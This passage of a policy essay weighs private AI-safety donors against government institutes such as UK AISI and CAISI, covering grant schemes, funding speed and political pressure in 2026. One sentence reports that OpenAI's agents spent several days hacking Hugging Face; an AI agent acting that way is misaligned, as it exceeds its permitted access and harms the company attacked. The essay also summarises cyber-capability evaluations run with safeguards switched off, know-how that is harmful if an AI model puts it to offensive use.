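There is less evidence on whether private gifts make governments spend less. In *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, Heutel (2012) found no sign in a large set of American tax returns that donations affected public grants, but a typical gift is too small for an official to notice. Heutel accepts that the effect could matter for a foundation making a large gift, and mentions the common worry that the Gates Foundation's grants have led governments to spend less of their own money on health.

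The same problem could arise with the American institute, CAISI. Coefficient Giving commits far more each year than Congress gives CAISI, so a legislator could reasonably ask why taxpayers should pay at all. Nobody seems to have made this argument in the budget debate, but that is weak evidence that it had no influence, since legislators don't have to explain why they left a budget line small.

Under the rules of one British scheme, a donor can displace public money. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, applicants to its £5 million Challenge Fund are expected to propose research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". A team can't honestly meet that condition if a donor has already agreed to pay for the work, or has promised to pay if the application fails. A donor who wants the state to contribute should therefore leave a distinct piece of the work unfunded and not promise to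 cover it as a fallback.

Donors don't reliably fill the gap when public money falls, either. As American government funding weakened in 2025, many charities expected foundations to make up the difference, but foundations often couldn't (NonProfit PRO, *Nonprofits Say Foundation Funding Didn't Meet Expectations in 2025, New Data Shows*). Private funders of AI safety could easily replace CAISI's budget, but not its access.

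People are harder to replace than money. UK AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to its *The Alignment Project*. Staff also leave the institute for donor-funded groups. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, now leads one called Resolution, which has hired from the institute. Each move may be good for the person and the work, but it would be a mistake to count the new employer's whole budget as extra research. Donors can help by training more people. Coefficient Giving has supported BlueDot Impact, whose online courses had trained over 4,500 people by 2025. Some of those people went on to work at UK AISI, though some trainees would have entered the field without the courses.

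### Tools that institutes adopt

The cheapest way for a donor to help a public institute is to pay once for something the institute can use for free. Coefficient Giving supported two such benchmarks. Cybench, built by Percy Liang's group at Stanford, uses tasks from hacking competitions to measure how well an AI model can break into computer systems. LAB-Bench tests practical skills in biology research, such as reading protocols and working with DNA sequences. Coefficient Giving says AI safety institutes adopted both, and that testers use them to examine frontier models before release. This is a funder's account of its own success, and it doesn't show what the institutes would have done without them. They might have bought similar tests or written their own a year later.

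It can still make financial sense for a donor to pay for developing a benchmark that a government institute then runs. Developing a benchmark takes months of expert work, while running it takes some computing power and a few staff. The institute needs no new budget line, and the donor has no continuing bill, at least until models improve enough to make the test too easy. Research ideas can also move from privately funded groups to government institutes. Redwood Research's early work on controlling untrustworthy AI systems was privately funded, and UK AISI now has researchers working on the subject too.

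A service that costs money every year is much harder to hand over. In 1973 the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, an American health funder, offered $15 million to help regions link their ambulances and hospitals by radio, and it paid for 44 such systems. Congress passed a law to fund emergency medical services the same year, and Americans now expect their local governments to provide an emergency number and send an ambulance. The foundation can't take all the credit, because federal officials had started funding their own trials in 1972. It probably sped up a change that would have happened anyway, which is still very valuable in emergency medicine.

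Donors still pay for most of Britain's lifeboat service. A charity, now the Royal National Lifeboat Institution, has run most of the lifeboats since 1824. It accepted a government subsidy from 1854 to 1869 and then gave it up. By most accounts the lifeboats work very well, but anyone who paid for the first boats expecting the Admiralty to take them over would have been wrong. A privately funded laboratory that tests every new AI model is more like a lifeboat service than a benchmark, because it needs continuing funding. Its donors should not count on the government taking over.

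### The Alignment Project

Donors and governments can also pay for research together. The largest such scheme in AI safety is the Alignment Project, which UK AISI launched in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. That was a significant sum for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared it with the roughly $12 million that Coefficient Giving had put into technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. (Coefficient Giving was also Transformer's main funder.)

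By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. Its public backers include the British, Canadian and Australian institutes and two British research funders. The companies Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and OpenAI also joined, as did Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and several smaller funds from philanthropy and venture capital. Coefficient Giving is not among the backers. Few of the backers have published what they gave, so it is impossible to tell how much of the total is public money or whether the British government put in less as others joined.

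OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the growth since the launch. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the money had no influence on the selection process and paid for more of the good projects that had already passed review. If so, the grant fairly clearly added to other funding rather than replacing it. It covered roughly twelve projects at the average of about £450,000 each. These were presumably the ones nearest the cut-off, so they may be worth less than the average project, but OpenAI was able to fund them without hiring any grantmakers. That would suit a funder as short of staff as Coefficient Giving.

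UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications came in from 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 based on their relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team. Those applicants spent about four weeks improving their plans and budgets with a research sponsor from the institute. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won grants of between £50,000 and £1 million. That was about one in thirteen of all applicants and nearly three in five of those shortlisted.

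The winners include mathematicians, economists and computer scientists, many of whom a donor specialising in AI safety might never have met. Others were familiar to such donors, including LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded and that already had substantial private backing. It won a grant for a system meant to judge how reliable information is. Bengio also sits on the advisory board that guides the funding project's research focus. That doesn't mean the grant was undeserved, but in such a small field a public fund can't easily find expert advisers who have no connection to the applicants.

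A funder with a national remit can also join an international scheme without sending its money abroad. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, for example, chose four Canadian projects and gave each $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026).

In February, UK AISI promised that applications for another round would open in the summer, and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* repeated the promise. By August, the project's website said that UK AISI was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. Britain has the most stable public budget in the field, yet its flagship grant scheme missed its second round within months of announcing it. A donor who had stopped funding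 alignment research because they expected that round would have left a funding gap.

### Whether safety groups should apply for government grants

Some people in the field argue that safety organisations should apply for far more public money. One reason is that private funders can't support everything worth doing, although this has become less true as Coefficient Giving's budget has grown. Another is that early applications could set a precedent. Governments that want to look active on AI will soon have money to give away and little idea of what to fund. If their first applications come from well-connected groups whose work has little to do with safety, officials will come to see that work as normal and serious safety proposals as odd.

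The Alignment Project is only partial evidence for this prediction. UK AISI had its own alignment researchers, some of the field's best-known scientists as advisers and far more applicants than it could fund, so it didn't need a few more applications to learn what good work looked like. The argument is more convincing for a general science funder, such as the US National Science Foundation or the EU's Horizon Europe programme, where the officials running a new AI safety call may never have seen a proposal on the subject.

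However, applying for public money can take a lot of time. Herbert and colleagues estimated in 2013 that Australian medical researchers spent an average of 34 working days on each proposal. Horizon Europe usually wants a group of partners from several countries, which can take months to assemble. By contrast, the Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* set out a call in autumn 2026 for work on the role of middle powers in AI, with about $10 million available. The first application was meant to take under an hour, and the foundation expected to decide within eight weeks.

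Governments can save applicants a lot of time by asking only a shortlist for full proposals. If all 800 applicants to the Alignment Project had spent 34 days on a full proposal, they would have used 453 days for every grant awarded. At £500 a day, that time would be worth about £227,000, or half the average grant. If the first stage had instead taken three days, and only the 101 shortlisted applicants had spent another 20, the total would have been 74 days per grant, worth about £37,000. The three and 20 days are guesses, but the saving would be large under almost any realistic numbers. Safety groups should look for funding calls with a short first stage, and donors with access to a minister could ask for more of them.

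Government grants also come with conditions. The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears, once grantees have reported on their milestones, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. A university can wait for its money, but a new non-profit has to pay salaries in the meantime. A group spending a £450,000 grant evenly over one year would spend £37,500 a month. If reporting and payment took two months, it would need about £75,000 in the bank before it could safely start. Grantees also cannot negotiate the standard agreement with the British government, according to a passage from the application page that appears in *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals*. Those funded by other members of the coalition may get different terms. In the United States, new clauses let federal agencies end a grant for their own convenience, according to Granted AI, a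 company that sells help with grant applications. If that is right, a three-year federal grant is worth noticeably less than a three-year private one.

Established groups with some reserves should therefore apply for public grants when a call is really about safety and the first stage is short. A team of three that could get the same money from a private fund with an hour's work mostly shouldn't. Newcomers have one argument for applying, though, because Heutel found that public grants attract more private donations to younger charities. This fits the idea that donors know less about younger charities and so learn more from an official endorsement. The big safety funders have their own experts and may not care about the endorsement, but a rich person new to the subject might.

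Donors can make it easier to apply for public grants, at little cost. They could pay for an experienced grant writer for several groups to share, or lend a small non-profit the £75,000 it needs while it waits for the government to pay. Once the loan is repaid, the same money can help another group the next year. If the loan lets a team accept a £450,000 public grant that the team would otherwise have to refuse, few ordinary grants would achieve as much for the same money.

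### When to leave, match or keep paying

A donor can leave a line of work to the state if the state would do it anyway, has money for several years and publishes enough for outsiders to use the results. Much of UK AISI's testing probably meets these conditions. The donor should still withdraw gradually, because a programme can change its plans even when its budget is secure, as the Alignment Project did. Cutting a grant by a third each year gives the grantee and the donor time to find out whether the public money arrives.

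Matching makes sense when the private money changes what the government does, or when a public body has already chosen good projects but has run out of funds. In the first case, an offer can seem to change government spending when it doesn't. If a minister has already budgeted £2 million and a donor offers £2 million on condition that the government does the same, the offer brings in no extra public money. It is better to make the gift conditional on the government spending more than it did the year before. The second kind of match is simpler. Experts assessed 41 proposals that made the Alignment Project's shortlist but didn't win a grant. Some were probably weak, but a donor who asked those applicants for their proposals and reviews would have a better starting point than an open call for applications.

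Where public money is small, uncertain or tied to aims the donor doesn't share, the donor should keep paying and stop treating the grant as temporary. Most independent testing in the United States is in this position for now. The donor could reasonably review the decision when Congress passes a budget for CAISI, but a larger budget would justify cutting the grant only if the new money paid for the same work and the institute resumed publishing its results.

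## Speed

Congress may not settle CAISI's budget until spring, while a foundation can approve a grant of the same size in under two weeks. Speed is therefore the most obvious advantage for a donor to claim, but it has three parts, and a funder can be quick at one and slow at the others. Decision time runs from an applicant's first contact with the funder to a yes or no. Start-up time runs from the decision until the work is under way, with people hired and computers running. Stopping time is how long a funder needs to end or redirect work that is no longer useful.

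### How public money moves

When an American agency wants to do something new, most of the delay comes before any researcher can apply. Planning starts about 18 months before the fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process Timeline* (2025). The White House budget office usually sends out instructions in spring, and agencies submit their requests around September, 13 months before the year begins. The budget office then tells each agency how much of its request it has approved. By law the president must send the budget to Congress by the first Monday in February, which leaves Congress about eight months to pass the spending laws. Once a law passes, the budget office releases the money in portions, and only then can the agency hire people or award grants. Agencies have little authority to move money to other purposes after that, so redirecting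 a programme can be as slow as starting one.

Congress rarely passes its spending bills on time. It has passed at least one stopgap funding law in all but three of the fiscal years from 1977 to 2025, and agencies have spent an average of 118 days on stopgap funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2025). These laws usually forbid agencies to start activities that they didn't fund the year before, and often forbid them to make final decisions on new grants. A new programme therefore usually has to wait, unless Congress writes in an exception or the agency has money left from earlier years.

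Planning for the fiscal 2027 budget should have begun around April 2025. The spending bills were still unfinished on 30 November 2026, after two partial shutdowns earlier that year, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the appropriations committee, expected another stopgap lasting until February or March, and the White House has reportedly suggested 31 March. If Congress passes a full budget then, an official who proposed a new programme when planning began will have waited two years for funding. Existing programmes have trouble planning too. The Senate's appropriators proposed a modest increase for the National Science Foundation (NSF) only in November, in contrast to the House, according to *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026). The bill to put CAISSI into law wouldn't shorten the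 wait, because an authorisation provides no money.

UK AISI already had a budget when it opened the Alignment Project, so its applicants faced a much shorter process. It planned to launch the call on 30 July 2025, close it on 10 September and announce a shortlist a week later. Full proposals were due on 15 October, and decisions were due between 5 and 19 November. Winners would then have two weeks to sign, and work would ideally start within two weeks after that. On this plan, a team that applied on the last day would get an answer in eight to ten weeks and could start work by mid-December.

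The UK government announced the first awards on 20 February 2026, three months after the last planned decision date. Some winners may have heard privately before then, but the one week planned for sorting applications looks unrealistic in hindsight, since more than 800 arrived. For its smaller Challenge Fund, UK AISI allowed two to four weeks for shortlisting, about two for the full application and up to four for the decision, which also comes to eight to ten weeks.

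The British institute can easily stop funding a project. The Alignment Project pays in arrears, so the institute has little money at risk if a project fails.

### How quickly donors decide

Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for it 12 days after the first conversation. That is as much as Congress gave CAISI for all of fiscal 2026.

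Coefficient Giving changed its procedures to decide faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. Staff also do shorter investigations and have dropped some steps that added delay, especially for grants they consider clearly good enough. Coefficient Giving offered the Tsimerman grant as an example but gave no average, so its typical decision probably takes longer.

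Other private funders vary widely in speed. Manifund, which lets selected individuals make grants on their own judgement, reports turning some around in days. Lightcone Commons, a new fund with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others, closed its first round on 23 August 2026 and planned to give its recommendations two months later, on 23 October. UK AISI allows itself about as long. The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed its 2026 rounds between April and July and scheduled its recommendations for September to November. Applicants therefore can't assume that a private fund will answer sooner than a public one.

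Decision time may also be a small part of the total time a grant takes to produce results. Tsimerman's institute still has to hire staff and persuade mathematicians to change subject, which could easily take a year. If Coefficient Giving had taken six weeks to decide, the first results would have come about a month later. Coefficient Giving argues that money today is worth more than money in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan. That is a good reason to fund a field early, but it doesn't show that a grant needs approval in 12 days rather than 40.

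None of these figures includes the time a funder takes to notice that something needs funding. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving admitted it had been "slow to act" on the view that more capable AI made technical safety work more valuable, and was "playing catch-up". It was glad that the much smaller AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been making some grants in that area before Coefficient Giving expanded its work there in 2025. The Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with more money than Coefficient Giving had put into technical alignment and oversight the year before, by Transformer's count.

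UK AISI says it moves quickly because its unusual structure inside government lets it "operate like a startup". That claim comes from a recruitment pitch, and the late awards and missing second round are less consistent with it. Still, the institute hired more than 100 technical staff within three years of its launch, while Coefficient Giving, which has far more money, still says staff time is its main constraint.

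### Why a deadline matters

Speed is worth more when there is less time left. As an invented example, suppose research yields one unit of value a month until a deadline, after which it is useless, perhaps because the AI systems it was meant to make safe are already in use. A donor can start the work at month 1. If the donor does nothing, there is a 60 per cent chance that the government will start the same work at month 14, and otherwise nobody will.

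| | 24-month deadline | 120-month deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Output if the donor pays | 23 | 119 |
| Expected output if the donor does nothing | 6 | 63.6 |
| What the donor adds | 17 (74%) | 55.4 (47%) |
| Part due to starting 13 months sooner | 13 | 13 |
| Part due to the risk that the government never starts | 4 | 42.4 |

The donor's head start adds 13 units in both cases. That is more than half of everything the research could produce with two years left, but only 11 per cent with ten years left. In the longer case, the donor mostly insures against the government never acting, which a slow donor can do almost as well as a fast one. Starting at month 6 instead of month 1 would reduce the donor's contribution by 5 units either way, which is 29 per cent under the short deadline and 9 per cent under the long one.

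Being able to stop funding matters more under the long deadline. If the donor withdraws when government funding begins, it pays for an expected 55 months of work instead of 119, and the same research gets done. Under the short deadline, it pays for 17 months instead of 23. A donor that has committed ten years of funding can't make that saving.

The steady rate of one unit a month is a simplification. Early work may make later work more productive, which would favour speed, but researchers may also learn during the first year that the original plan was wrong. Coefficient Giving leans towards the short deadline. It thinks AI powerful enough to transform society could arrive within a few years, and one of its teams works on what to do in that case. It is uncertain about this forecast and thinks most of its work is worth doing on longer timelines too.

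### Fast money in the pandemic

The best-known experiment in quick private funding began in April 2020, when a small group set up Fast Grants to pay for COVID-19 research. They launched about ten days after having the idea. The application form was meant to take under half an hour, and the first applicants got decisions within 48 hours. During 2020 the programme raised more than $50 million and made over 260 grants, averaging about $190,000.

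The organisers later surveyed the scientists they had funded and reported in the online magazine Future that 32 per cent said the grant had sped up their work by a few months, and 64 per cent said the work wouldn't have happened without it. These figures may be too favourable, since they are recipients' opinions collected by their funder. The organisers thought that most of the 64 per cent might have found money eventually. They judged that the programme had brought some important work forward by perhaps six months, but hadn't changed the timeline for vaccines, which mattered most. Its clearer successes were supporting a saliva test developed at Yale and helping to increase American sequencing of virus samples roughly sixfold around the start of 2021.

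Fast Grants delivered money for several drug trials in days, but few of the trials took place, typically because university ethics boards and similar bodies were slow to approve them. An AI safety group could be held up in the same way if it gets a grant quickly but needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased model.

Parts of the American government also moved quickly. Most federal science grants take nine to twelve months to review, according to IFP's *How the NSF Moved Faster than the NIH During COVID-19* (2023), but Congress lets the NSF skip outside peer review for urgent or exploratory projects. The NSF mainly used that power to make over 800 pandemic grants worth $140 million in 2020, nearly three times what Fast Grants raised. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) must use outside reviewers for most grants. It still got money to makers of COVID-19 tests in an average of 35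 days, with help from industry experts who gave up whole working weeks for little or no pay.

| Funder or programme | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants, first round | Application to decision | 48 hours |
| Coefficient Giving, Tsimerman grant | First conversation to approval | 12 days |
| Fast Grants, later rounds | Application to grant | Up to two weeks |
| NSF urgent and exploratory grants | Application to funding | Usually under a month |
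| NIH programme for test makers | Application to funding | 35 days on average |
| Lightcone Commons | Closing date to recommendations | Two months (planned) |
| Alignment Project | Closing date to decision | Eight to ten weeks (planned) |
| Most federal science grants | Review | Nine to twelve months |

The pandemic programmes suggest that a government can decide almost as fast as a donor when it already has the money and the legal power to skip steps. A donor's speed advantage is much larger when the government would first need a new budget.

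### When haste is worth the risk

Fast Grants could work quickly partly because universities had already done much of the checking. Only scientists who ran their own laboratories and were already working on COVID-19 could apply. A new AI safety organisation has no comparable track record, and the Tsimerman grant was about fifty times the size of the average Fast Grant. Even the organisers of Fast Grants doubted that 48 hours was always the right target.

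When a grant needs only one approval besides the investigator's, fewer people have a chance to spot a problem. How much that matters again depends on the deadline. Suppose an extra month of checks would catch every harmful grant, each of which would do as much harm as a good grant does good, but would also lose one month's output from each good grant. Leaving the government out of the calculation, the checks are worth doing if more than about 4 per cent of grants are harmful when the deadline is 24 months away, or more than about 1 per cent when it is 120 months away. A funder who expects powerful AI soon can therefore defend looser checks on ordinary research, but hardly on work that could spread a dangerous technique.

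A hurried mistake can also spread, because smaller donors may take a large grant from Coefficient Giving as evidence that somebody has examined the group closely, and donate to it themselves. The more of the field's money comes from one funder, the fewer people are likely to evaluate groups independently.

Growth is another risk. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to propose bigger budgets, and Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity with its new grant. A group that triples in size has to find managers as well as researchers, often from other safety organisations, and will have to lay people off if the money later stops. Coefficient Giving accepts that not every organisation should grow, but it may misjudge which ones can if it investigates only briefly.

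Speed most clearly helps when a known team is about to lose something that money can save. When biology laboratories shut during the pandemic, Addgene, a non-profit that supplies them with materials, ran badly short of funds, and Fast Grants helped keep it running. A safety team whose public grant has just ended is in a similar position, as is an evaluator with a few weeks to test a model before release. A quick funding decision may also determine whether a researcher leaves an AI company to start a safety project. Coefficient Giving is looking for founders among such researchers through a programme called Project Tailwind.

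A large new institute gains less from a quick decision on its full budget, because it can't spend most of the money for months. Within days, the donor could approve enough money for the founders to start hiring, then take the next three months to decide whether to fund the rest.

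## Tolerance for political risk

Governments leave some useful work undone because no official wants to answer for it, even when they could fund it quickly. People who say that donors can take more risks than governments often mean two different kinds of risk. One is the risk that a project fails, which donors accept under Karnofsky's hits-based giving. The other is political risk, the chance that a project works and angers somebody powerful. An attempt to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe may well achieve nothing, but it carries little political risk. A routine test may show that a new model from a company the government favours helps amateurs make weapons, and the official who publishes that result could lose their job.

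The argument for leaving politically risky work to donors runs as follows:

1. Public institutes answer to politicians.
2. Because of this, they avoid, soften or withhold work that would embarrass those politicians.
3. Private funders face no such pressure.
4. So work that would embarrass politicians falls to private funders.

Even if government institutes avoid politically embarrassing work and private donors are more willing to support it, it doesn't follow that donors should fund it. The work may be worthless, or a donor might be willing to pay for a test that nobody outside government has the access to run. Donors don't have to be free of all political pressure, though. They only need to face less of it than an institute does, or face it at different times.

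Governments sometimes protect people whose job is to criticise them. Britain's National Audit Office and the US Government Accountability Office regularly criticise government departments, and the law protects them when they do. CAISSI has no such protection because it doesn't yet have a basis in statute.

### CAISSI in 2026

In April, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISSI's director, and the White House had him removed four days later. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. Chris Fall, a Commerce Department adviser who once ran the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced Burns. Also in April, the administration fired all 22 members of the independent board that oversees the National Science Foundation, according to a dismissed member cited in CBS News' *Trump administration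 fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation*. In May, the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about CAISSI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without giving a reason.

Trump's executive order of 2 June told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing several unnamed people, reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (relayed in Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). On 26 June the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI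 publish "to the extent possible". He argued in *CAISI Letter* (2026) that open findings help outside researchers and that CAISI had been useful in exposing weaknesses in Chinese models.

Fall resigned in July after three months. A department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, was still CAISI's acting director in early November.

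The first questions from Congress came in August, when five Democratic senators asked the administration for its policy on limiting access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). Ten days later Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, asked the commerce secretary to explain the departures, the deleted web page and the blocked reports (Khanna, 2026). His letter cites press reports that the White House had forced out Fall as well as Burns, which conflicts with the official's account.

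In November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, carried by ABC News, attributes this to two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI.

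### What CAISSI withheld and what it kept publishing

CAISSI kept publishing after the June instruction. It released reports on three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, along with guidance on preparing for AI incidents and the draft on uplift. NIST's list of the centre's news shows no report devoted to an American model in those months or in the year before, and the last joint test with the British before a model's release dates from the Biden years. The instruction may have stopped reports that were close to publication, but it may also have confirmed an existing habit of not publishing on American models.

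The reports on Chinese models do contain some information about American ones. CAISI (2026), still under its earlier name, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and similar in cyber skills to Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Both American models were several months old by then, so the comparisons were of limited use to anyone worried about the newest systems.

Security is the most respectable reason for the halt, since a public ranking of models by hacking ability could help attackers choose one. However, a few days before Kimi K3 could be downloaded, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) publicly reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. That is surely at least as useful to a criminal as a report on an American model that runs on its maker's computers behind working safeguards. Results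 from unreleased American models are more sensitive, and companies may have shared them in confidence. Security could therefore still explain part of the difference, but a wish to protect American companies from bad publicity would explain it just as well.

Khanna complained about another omission, which does not fit the argument well. CAISI's latest reports on Chinese models, he said, no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the centre to study both and publish its findings "as appropriate". Such findings would embarrass Beijing rather than Washington. Officials may have left the topics out for diplomatic reasons, or because they had too few staff to do the work.

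CAISSI's year therefore strongly supports the first premise and partly supports the second. The White House removed a director in four days and, if Transformer is right, did so because of a former employer rather than anything CAISSI had found. Staff who saw this may have become more careful about what they write, but that would be almost impossible to tell from outside, because a softened report looks like any other. Political pressure can also favour openness, as when Budd and Khanna, who belong to opposite parties, both asked CAISSI to publish more. Congress can press the administration through letters, hearings and budgets, but it doesn't direct CAISSI's staff day to day.

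Some people welcome closer ties with the White House because they think these could bring CAISSI prominence and perhaps money. The argument has some merit. When the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models earlier in the year, Fall reportedly received a briefing on what they could do, and CAISSI seems to have tested one of them days before it went offline. But according to Transformer, the tests had little influence on the decision, which a handful of people with influence over the president fought over. No official or company has a legal duty to act on CAISSI's findings. The centre also has little money, even with a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which adds about $5 million a year to its appropriation for two years.

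Britain's institute, UK AISI, has close ties to the government but still publishes test results. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. In July UK AISI published the results of cyber tests on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and said it would run the same tests on Kimi K3. Those models are Chinese, but some of the institute's findings on American models are public too. OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that UK AISI found, and none that CAISI found.

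The comparison makes Britain look slightly better than it should. The companies write those documents, so they have a say in what readers learn. A British minister also has less to lose from an unflattering report, because the companies are American. This is good news for an American donor because one public institute can embarrass the leading developers with little political risk to itself, as long as they keep giving it access.

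### Testing and inquiry with private money

Private groups kept measuring American models by name while CAISI did not. METR, a non-profit in California, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR runs on donations and has a policy of taking no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Epoch AI runs benchmarks and collects data on chips, spending and the pace of progress. Most of its recent money comes from Coefficient Giving, whose new grant will also pay for programmes on the economics of AI. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems, and Epoch admitted in early 2025 that it should have disclosed this sooner.

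Such groups can publish what CAISSI apparently may not, but they often have less access to the models. The Kimi K3 report shows how much this access matters. One of its tests is ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It measures how far a model gets in turning each of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser into a working attack. On average, the strongest models ran code of their choice on the target in 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 never did. UK AISI and CAISSI got the American models' results with the companies' safeguards switched off. A private tester using the public version would meet refusals, and could not always tell whether the model lacked an ability or its safeguards were blocking it.

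The two institutes also tested models on a simulated attack against a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Leading American models completed 28.5 steps on average and Kimi K3 completed 17. A donor could pay for a similar network but not for the unlocked models, although some companies have given outside evaluators early access.

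After OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the donor-funded Redwood Research, helped conduct an independent investigation. An official might have hesitated to start this work, because it concerned a company whose voluntary cooperation the government was relying on. Coefficient Giving cites the investigation as one of the achievements behind its latest grant to Redwood, but it is Redwood's main backer, so its praise is not independent. Greenblatt also lacked an air accident investigator's legal power to demand records, and could examine only what the companies agreed to hand over or had already made public.

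The most direct challenge to official secrecy came from Protect Democracy, a non-profit outside the AI safety field that often goes to court over presidential power. On 7 August it asked four federal agencies for the text of the government's framework for reviewing AI models before release. It also asked which companies were taking part, on what terms and under what legal authority. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the records would lose their value within weeks, partly because two leading AI companies were reportedly preparing public share offerings that would be among the largest ever.

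It sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists the defendants as the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science. The White House replied that some of the tests could involve classified information. A spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* said that the other tests being unclassified "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

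Later that month the two sides reached an agreement, but the White House cyber office then refused in writing to provide the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* that the office had a new director. The new director could take a different view, though nothing suggests that the change was related to the dispute.

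The suit has so far failed to obtain the framework. It did produce a written refusal, which a judge can review, and it showed that the government was unwilling to release even the unclassified parts it considered important. Protect Democracy asks the public for donations but is not an AI safety group, so a funder that looks only at the usual safety organisations would have missed it. A donor who spent a few hundred thousand dollars on legal fees might open up information that research could not replace. The chance of success looks low, but the cost is small compared with Redwood's $70 million.

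### Pressure on donors

Private funders face some political pressure. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of spreading fear about AI to win regulation that suited the company. Sacks was attacking a developer rather than a foundation, but Tallinn and Moskovitz were both early investors in Anthropic, and Burns's removal suggests that a past connection with the company can be enough for someone to lose an official post. Officials could be less willing to listen to a safety group that takes money from either donor, however good its research is.

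The government has also used its powers against private companies. Export controls took two products, Mythos and Fable, off the market. Protect Democracy accuses the administration of punishing AI companies for refusing to allow some uses of their technology. This matters to donors even when nobody threatens them, because a developer that fears the White House may become more careful about which outsiders it lets test its models.

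The most obvious way for the government to punish an American foundation is through the tax system. Trump said in 2025 that the government would take away Harvard University's tax exemption. That September, a presidential memorandum on political violence told the tax authorities to make sure no tax-exempt group was financing such violence. In a lawsuit against the Treasury that cites the memorandum, Protect Democracy (2026) stresses that antifa, one of the White House's declared targets, is not a formal organisation and has no single leader or manifesto. A target that vague gives officials a lot of discretion. Paying for tests of AI models is very different from anything the memorandum describes, but an investigation takes money and staff time even when it finds nothing.

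Foundations have much better defences than CAISSI. Federal law forbids the president to ask for an audit of a particular taxpayer, and a charity that loses its exemption can challenge the decision in court. The process would probably take months or years, whereas Burns had four days. A foundation can also keep making grants while it fights, which an official who has lost their job cannot do. The argument therefore holds in a weaker form. Politicians can hurt private funders, but doing so takes longer, harms the politicians more and is subject to court review.

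Some donors may choose not to use that freedom. Good Ventures already declines to fund some subjects. Coefficient Giving recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. A funder with a policy team there has sound reasons to stay on good terms with officials, which also gives it a reason to hesitate before funding an investigation that would embarrass them. A smaller donor with no such team may be freer to act. So may one based abroad, such as Macroscopic in Switzerland, although its American grantees would still be exposed to political risk.

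Concentrated funding makes the problem worse. If one foundation supplies more than half of the field's private money, an administration that frightens that foundation can quieten dozens of groups at once, perhaps while it is also quietening CAISSI. Safety groups therefore have a political reason, as well as the usual financial ones, to want several large funders.

### Preparing for an institute's silence

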